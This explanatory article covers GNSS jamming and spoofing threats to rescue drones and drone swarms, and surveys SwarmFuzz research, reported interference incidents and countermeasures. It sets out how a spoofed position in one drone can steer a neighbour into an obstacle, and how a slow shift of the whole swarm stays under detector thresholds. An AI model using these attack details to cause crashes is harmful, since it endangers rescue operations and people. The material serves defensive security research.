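In an invented example, drone 1 is in sector A and drone 3 is 1,000 metres north of it. Drone 2 reports that it is 1,000 metres east of drone 1 but is only 100 metres east.

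| Pair of drones | Distance from reported positions | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,000 m | 100 m |
| 1 and 3 | 1,000 m | 1,000 m |
| 2 and 3 | 1,414 m | 1,005 m |

Both mismatches involve drone 2, so its position is probably the false one. The two distances place it 100 metres either east or west of drone 1, and a fourth drone or drone 2's recent movements could show which. The planner can then record the search under sector A and send the next drones to sector B. Correcting the log is more useful than excluding the drone because it also shows which ground still needs searching.

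Vijay and colleagues tested the method in simulation and in experiments that combined real small drones with virtual ones. It works better for a drone that has been fed false data than for a malicious one, which could presumably delay its ranging signals to appear further away.

### Interference near rescue work in 2025 and 2026

Most documented interference with satellite navigation near rescue work is jamming. In the most serious case, a medical plane crashed into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico before dawn on 14 May 2026, killing four people. Federal investigators found that the US military was jamming GPS throughout the area at the time (Funk, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026). Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) traces the jamming to an exercise at the White Sands Missile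 Range.

The military had warned pilots to expect the jamming, which was not an attack on the plane. Experts told Funk that the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. In August, investigators were still examining whether the jamming had contributed to the crash, according to Walsh (2026), in *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident*. The investigators do not expect to name a cause until 2027.

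Ships and aircraft around the Baltic Sea have repeatedly had trouble with positioning signals. *Erityisesti itäisellä Suomenlahdella varoitetaan häiriöistä* (Tuomisto, 2025) describes warnings for the eastern Gulf of Finland and attributes the interference to Russian equipment that can block the signals with noise. In June 2026, the coast guard chief of Åland, an archipelago between Sweden and Finland, warned that people at sea would notice disturbances that summer (Slotte, 2026, *Varning för signalstörningar på Östersjön*).

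GPS interference spread across Sweden, Finland and Estonia from 21 to 23 November 2026. Sweden's transport agency found no sign of a natural cause but declined to blame a foreign state without specific evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer mainly suspected Russia, while an analyst traced the interference over Stockholm to a ship with its tracker off. Katola also reports that interference forced a Finnair flight to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and that the plane landed safely from another direction.

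These reports concern ordinary traffic, but rescue crews in the same waters use the same signals. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites two United Nations bodies on the growing exposure of emergency responders and humanitarian services, and an estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

In 2026, during Norway's annual Jammertest exercise, organisers made a helicopter's GPS show for 40 minutes that it was flying into the sea, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026). The drone in the earlier example needs 33 minutes for its sector, so a receiver can be deceived for long enough to cover the whole search. The test does not show that a search team would fail to notice.

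No deliberate attack on a robotic rescue fleet appears to be on public record. Researchers have considered the possibility since at least 2012, when *Securing Mobile CPSs against Stealthy Attacks* (Guirguis) modelled an attacker who interferes with an agent looking for a moving target and named search and rescue as one scenario. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because rescue teams have had few robotic fleets and a successful attack could look like an ordinary search that found nobody.

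### Authenticated satellite signals

Receivers can reject many counterfeit signals if the satellites authenticate their messages. The European Union declared Galileo's free authentication service operational in July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, then reveals the key about half a minute later. The receiver uses the key to check the code, and checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo has signed. A forger can't calculate the right code for false data until the key is public, and a receiver with a roughly correct clock of its own can reject codes that arrive that late.

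The service authenticates the data but not the signal's arrival time, and receivers use both to calculate their position. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, causing receivers to calculate a false position from valid data. The open GPS signals had no comparable protection in 2025. That August, the United States launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, partly to test a method called Chimera, which also protects the part of the signal that receivers use for timing.

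Authentication lets a drone reject counterfeit signals and detect that it has no reliable position, so it can stop recording ground as searched. For the two-sector team, persistent spoofing would then have roughly the same effect as persistent jamming, and the chance of finding the person within two searches would rise from 49 to 63 per cent. Authentication can't restore a jammed signal, and it can't stop a dishonest drone from reporting a false position, because that drone's receiver works normally.

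## One misled drone that makes others in its swarm collide

A false position in a search log does harm later, when the planner sends the next drones to the wrong sector, but drones flying in formation react at once, because each steers partly by the positions its neighbours report. In simulations at the University of British Columbia, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) falsified one drone's position by 5 or 10 metres, and a different drone flew into an obstacle. In *SwarmFuzz*, they call this kind of weakness a swarm propagation vulnerability. In 2026, they extended the work to a second swarm algorithm and found even more failures in it.

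### Three pulls on every drone

The simulated swarms have no central controller. Each drone repeatedly reads its position from its satellite receiver, exchanges positions with the others and works out its own velocity. That velocity is the sum of three pulls:

$$v = v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{avoid}} + v_{\text{group}}$$

The first pull points toward the destination. The second points away from obstacles and from any drone that is too close. The third points toward neighbours that are too far away, which keeps the swarm together. Near an obstacle the three often conflict, so designers tune their relative strengths until the swarm gets past safely.

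In Yao and colleagues' example, five drones are flying to a destination, and there is an obstacle in front of drone 5. The attacker shifts drone 4's position to the right. Drone 5 then calculates that drone 4 is too far away, and the third pull turns drone 5 toward drone 4 and into the obstacle.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the obstacle is 10 metres ahead of drone 5 and extends from 1 metre left to 3 metres right of its straight path. Drone 4 is to the right, 2.5 metres further away than the formation requires, and each excess metre adds 0.2 metres a second to the pull. The table gives the rightward and forward components of each pull, in metres a second.

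| Pull on drone 5 | Drone 4 reports its true position | Drone 4 reports a position 5 m too far right |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Away from the obstacle | (−1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| Toward drone 4 | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Sum | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) |

Drone 5 reaches the obstacle after 2.5 seconds. With the true report, the drone has moved 2.5 metres left by then and clears the obstacle by 1.5 metres, but with the false report the drone flies straight into it.

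Every drone has followed its rules. Drone 4 reports the position its receiver computed, and drone 5 adds up its pulls correctly. Drone 5 also has the right position for the obstacle, so a better view of it would not by itself prevent the crash. In a real algorithm, the push away from an obstacle changes as the drone approaches. A crash occurs only if the false pull is strong enough to offset that push, as Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman explained in *Poster* (2022), an early report on the attack.

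A bigger error is not always more dangerous. If drone 4's position were wrong by 15 metres, drone 5 would, by the same calculation, move five metres to the right and pass safely on the other side.

The other drone can also stray farther than the size of the error. In the 2022 tests, a 5-metre error sometimes crashed a drone that would otherwise have passed 5 to 10 metres from the obstacle. The researchers left the explanation to later work. A likely reason is that the false pull changes the drone's velocity, so its effect on position grows for as long as the pull lasts. For example, an extra metre per second moves a drone an extra 8 metres in 8 seconds.

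### An error that single-drone detectors ignore

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker spoofs one drone's satellite receiver and knows the swarm's algorithm, its route and the coordinates of an obstacle along it. The attacker can't alter messages or add a drone to the swarm. Encrypting the messages wouldn't stop the attack, because drone 4 sends the false position itself. Methods that stop a robot from sending different values to different neighbours don't help either, because every neighbour receives the same false position.

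Most detectors built for single drones ignore errors below 10 metres. Yao and colleagues explain that a stricter detector would raise false alarms because errors this small are indistinguishable from ordinary GPS inaccuracy, for which they cite a 2008 performance standard. A drone flying alone can usually tolerate being a few metres off course, but in a swarm the neighbours respond to the error too.

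A swarm might also crash without an attacker. Drones flying close together share much of the ordinary error in their measured positions, so the distances calculated between them stay roughly right. But an error in just one receiver, perhaps from a signal that bounced off a building, could have the same effect as an attack. The simulations left out environmental noise, so they can't show how often this would happen.

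After a crash, investigators might examine the wrong drone, because the wrecked drone's receiver worked normally while the drone with the false position flew on. The researchers did not count collisions that involved the spoofed drone as successful attacks.

Deceiving only one drone may be harder than the threat model suggests, because a counterfeit signal can also reach its neighbours. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, discuss an earlier attack design in which each receiver needs its own transmitter, whose signal must reach no other receiver. They infer that if the drones are tens of metres apart, each transmitter would have to be within tens of metres of its target. If a single transmitter deceived the whole swarm, all the drones would compute nearly the same position, and comparing those positions with the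 known formation would expose the attack.

### Two tools that search for crashes

The attack works only with the right pair of drones, direction and timing. Yao and colleagues automated the search for these with a tool they called SwarmFuzz and later renamed SwarmFuzzGraph. It uses fuzzing, a method of testing software by trying many inputs until one causes a failure.

SwarmFuzzGraph first simulates a mission without an attack. It then builds a network in which one drone influences another if shifting the first would bring the second closer to the obstacle. It ranks the drones with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, and starts with influential drones and those that pass closest to the obstacle. For each pair of drones, it adjusts the attack's timing step by step to shrink the gap between drone and obstacle.

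The researchers tested it on a flocking algorithm they call Vicsek. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) reports flights of 30 real drones using this algorithm at 8 metres a second. Each simulated mission covered 233.5 metres, with one obstacle about halfway. No drones crashed without an attack, and SwarmFuzzGraph found a successful attack in 48.8 per cent of missions.

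That figure is the share of missions in which the tool found at least one successful attack. A careless attack would be much less likely to work. With five drones and a 10-metre error, SwarmFuzzGraph succeeded in 49 per cent of missions, while choosing drones and timing at random succeeded in 8 per cent, even with repeated attempts. The tool also simulates the exact mission it attacks, including where each drone starts. A real attacker would have less information and perhaps only one attempt.

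The 2026 tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, does not use the network of influence. It tries every pair of drones and simulates the mission both without an attack and with the longest possible one. If the second drone passes the obstacle on the left in one case and on the right in the other, an attack of some length in between should make it hit the obstacle. The tool finds that length by repeatedly halving the range. The invented example works the same way but varies the size of the error instead of its duration. Drone 5 passes on the left with no error, crashes with an error of 5 metres, and passes on the right with an error of 15 metres. Trying every pair makes SwarmFuzzBinary about four times slower than SwarmFuzzGraph.

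The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and error. The table shows the percentage of those missions in which each tool found a failure.

| Drones | Error | SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21 | 28 | 61 |
| 10 | 5 m | 36 | 42 | 87 |
| 15 | 5 m | 54 | 83 | 97 |
| 5 | 10 m | 49 | 49 | 75 |
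| 10 | 10 m | 59 | 65 | 99 |
| 15 | 10 m | 74 | 94 | 100 |
| Average | | 48.8 | 60.2 | 86.5 |

Soria, Schiano and Floreano (2020) found in *SwarmLab*, the simulator used for all these tests, that the 2002 Olfati-Saber algorithm gets drones through a field of obstacles faster than the Vicsek algorithm, but less smoothly. The Olfati-Saber algorithm's higher failure rate is surprising because it gives priority to avoiding collisions, while the Vicsek algorithm gives priority to keeping the formation.

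The two rates are not directly comparable, however. The Olfati-Saber swarms explored an area of 300 by 300 metres with 14 obstacles, and drones could fail by colliding with one another or by getting stuck. In one case, the false pull drew a drone toward an obstacle. Other drones hemmed it in, so it stopped, and another drone ran into it. In another case, two drones collided when their paths crossed near an obstacle. Swarms that put collision avoidance first still failed, but in different ways.

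### What a clean test is worth

SwarmFuzzGraph reports that a mission is resilient when it finds no successful attack. It found none against the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but SwarmFuzzBinary later found failures in 86.5 per cent of missions using that algorithm. SwarmFuzzGraph had reported those vulnerable missions as resilient too, so its result was no evidence that a mission was safe.

The researchers give two reasons. The network of influence did not match how these drones affected one another, so the tool tested the wrong pairs. The tool also adjusted the timing step by step, and could overshoot the attack it was looking for.

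Even for the Vicsek algorithm, finding no failures in a mission was unreliable evidence that the mission was safe. With 15 drones and a 5-metre error, SwarmFuzzGraph found no failures in 46 missions out of 100, while SwarmFuzzBinary found failures in 83. If both tools were run on the same missions, at least 29 of those 46 were vulnerable. SwarmFuzzBinary probably misses some failures too, because it tests only constant sideways errors that begin at the start of the mission.

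When a tool finds a crash, a designer can repeat it and change the swarm to prevent it. If the tool finds no crashes, its search may have missed some. The designer can test the search by giving the tool a swarm with a known weakness and checking that the tool finds it.

### Why larger swarms fail more often

In every column of the table, failures become more common as the swarm grows. Yao and colleagues traced this to how close the drones fly to the obstacle. Without an attack, at least one drone passed within 4 metres of it in 20 per cent of missions with five drones, 65 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with 15.

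The number of drones may matter less than how tightly they fly. All the swarms started within the same 50-metre range, so the larger ones were denser. A large swarm might do better than these results suggest if its drones had more space between them or its route was further from obstacles.

The 2022 tests grouped missions by how close a drone would have passed to the obstacle. Within 5 metres, a 5-metre error caused a crash in 76.67 per cent of missions and a 10-metre error in 93.33 per cent. At 5 to 10 metres, the rates fell to 15.94 and 39.13 per cent. Yao and colleagues report the first two figures as the attack's overall success rates, but those figures cover only the passes within 5 metres. All four percentages are consistent with 30 missions in the closer group and 69 in the other, which would make the overall rates about 34 and 56 per cent.

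Planning routes that stay farther from obstacles is therefore a simple precaution, but it makes the routes longer and may be impossible in a forest or between buildings.

### Removing the pull toward an obstacle

Yao and colleagues suggest tuning swarm algorithms with sensor errors in mind. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GO-Flock*, change the sum itself. When a drone is near an obstacle, their algorithm removes the part of its neighbours' pull that points toward the obstacle:

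$$\tilde{v} = v - (v \cdot \hat{n})\,\hat{n}$$

Here $v$ is the pull from a neighbour, and $\hat{n}$ is an arrow of length 1 that points from the obstacle toward the drone's planned path. In the invented example, $\hat{n}$ is (−1, 0) and the false pull is (1.5, 0), so the formula reduces the pull to zero. Drone 5 then moves at (−1.5, 4) and passes the obstacle with 2.75 metres to spare. The formula works even if the swarm doesn't detect the false position.

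Tan and colleagues considered ordinary flight, and their tests show that the pull between neighbouring drones can cause crashes even when every position is correct. They simulated six drones approaching one obstacle. When the flock split to pass on both sides, the two groups pulled on each other across the obstacle. In a simpler version of the algorithm, which used only the point on the obstacle nearest the drone, this pull drew the smaller group into the obstacle. With the full version, both groups got round and rejoined.

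In simulated forests, nine drones using the full algorithm completed about 90 per cent of runs without a collision. Tan and colleagues then flew six physical drones with three virtual ones among virtual trees. None of these tests included a false position. The change also does less to prevent collisions between drones, which was how the Olfati-Saber swarms failed. Near an obstacle, it relies more on drones in safer places to keep the drones apart.

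### Comparing positions with measured distances

A swarm can also try to correct the false position before other drones react to it. *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with measured distances between drones, which Vijay and colleagues also use. An elected leader collects the drones' reports and replaces any position that conflicts with most of the measured distances.

The method assumes that more than half the drones have correct positions and that no attacker controls any drone's computer or messages. The second assumption would be a serious weakness if an attacker did control them, but it suits this attack, which only makes the spoofed drone's receiver report a wrong position.

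Dev and colleagues simulated swarms in which nearly half the drones had false positions. After correction, the average error was about 19 metres in the smallest swarms and 0.28 metres in the largest. The 19-metre error is larger than the one Yao and colleagues introduced. One false position among five drones should be much easier to correct, because the other four drones still report their true positions.

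The check may still miss small errors, because the leader accepts any mismatch up to the normal average plus three standard deviations. If honest drones are off by 2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the limit is 5 metres, so the check would catch a 10-metre error but could miss one of 5 metres.

The check also has to be fast, because in SwarmFuzzBinary's successful attacks the false position lasted an average of 8 seconds with the Vicsek algorithm and just over 1 second with the Olfati-Saber algorithm.

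*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) also proposes reconstructing positions from the geometry of the swarm, because a single drone often can't detect a subtle attack. It blends the reconstructed position with the satellite position instead of replacing the satellite position entirely. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (2023) warns that reported positions and distances between pairs of drones are not enough to identify malicious drones. SwarmRaft doesn't have to identify them because it assumes there are none.

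### When the whole swarm shifts together

If an attacker shifts every drone's measured position by the same amount in the same direction, the calculated distances between drones stay the same, so comparing those distances doesn't reveal the attack. The pulls between neighbours would also stay correct, but a swarm that avoids obstacles by their map coordinates could fly into one.

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested a distance-based detector against a slow shift of this kind. The detector raised an alarm only 1.7 per cent of the time, less than its 5 per cent rate of false alarms. They propose giving some drones a second source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The swarm then works out the other drones' positions from the measured distances. In simulation, this located the drones without cameras to within about 0.4 metres while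 their satellite positions were off by about 10 metres.

The second source may itself drift, which gives a patient attacker some room. If it can drift at a rate $\gamma$ and the attack starts at time $t_s$ in a flight of length $T$, the detector can't reliably notice a shift slower than

$$v^* = \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

The detector has to tolerate a drift of up to $\gamma T$, and drift in the same direction as the attack can hide another $\gamma T$. The attack's total shift, $v(T - t_s)$, therefore has to exceed $2\gamma T$ to be detectable. With a drift of 1 centimetre a second and an attack that starts a quarter of the way into the flight, the detection limit is about 2.7 centimetres a second. In the simulations, measurement noise raised it by about 1.3, to 4 centimetres a second. An attacker who stayed just below that limit could shift the swarm by 10 metres in a little over four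 minutes.

In a later study, Park and Yoo look for evidence in the satellite signals themselves. A real satellite is so far away that its signal reaches a swarm as an almost flat wave. The wave from a transmitter only a few kilometres away is slightly curved, so it travels an extra $q^2/(2d)$ to reach a drone $q$ metres from the swarm's centre, where $d$ is the transmitter's distance in metres. That is about 20 centimetres for a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away. The attacker can delay the signal but can't flatten the wave, because the delay is the same for every drone.

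In simulations with 16 drones, the method detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second periods when the swarm flew straight, and in all of them when the swarm turned in formation and its receivers measured Doppler shifts precisely. An earlier countermeasure detected it in at most 5 per cent. Ten seconds is enough to catch a slow shift of the whole swarm, but many of the attacks that SwarmFuzzBinary found would have been over by then.

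### Evidence from real flights

Yao and colleagues produced all their crashes in a simulator, adding the false position in software. The closest real event they mention is a Hong Kong drone show where 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming, not a false position. As of 2023, they knew of no mainstream decentralized swarm system whose drones used other sensors to check one another's positions.

*Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) reports a real flight of 100 autonomous drones, far more than the 15 in the simulations. Those drones had separate destinations and coordinated only to avoid one another. Without a pull toward its neighbours, a drone can't be drawn into an obstacle as drone 5 was, though a false position could still make it swerve.

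*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights in which a flock of real drones met an intruder drone. The intruder was a physical object that the flock was supposed to react to, so the flights don't show what a false position would do. Researchers could test that in flight by adding an error to one drone's position in software, without counterfeiting a satellite signal, and having the swarm fly around a virtual obstacle, much as Tan and colleagues' drones flew among virtual trees.
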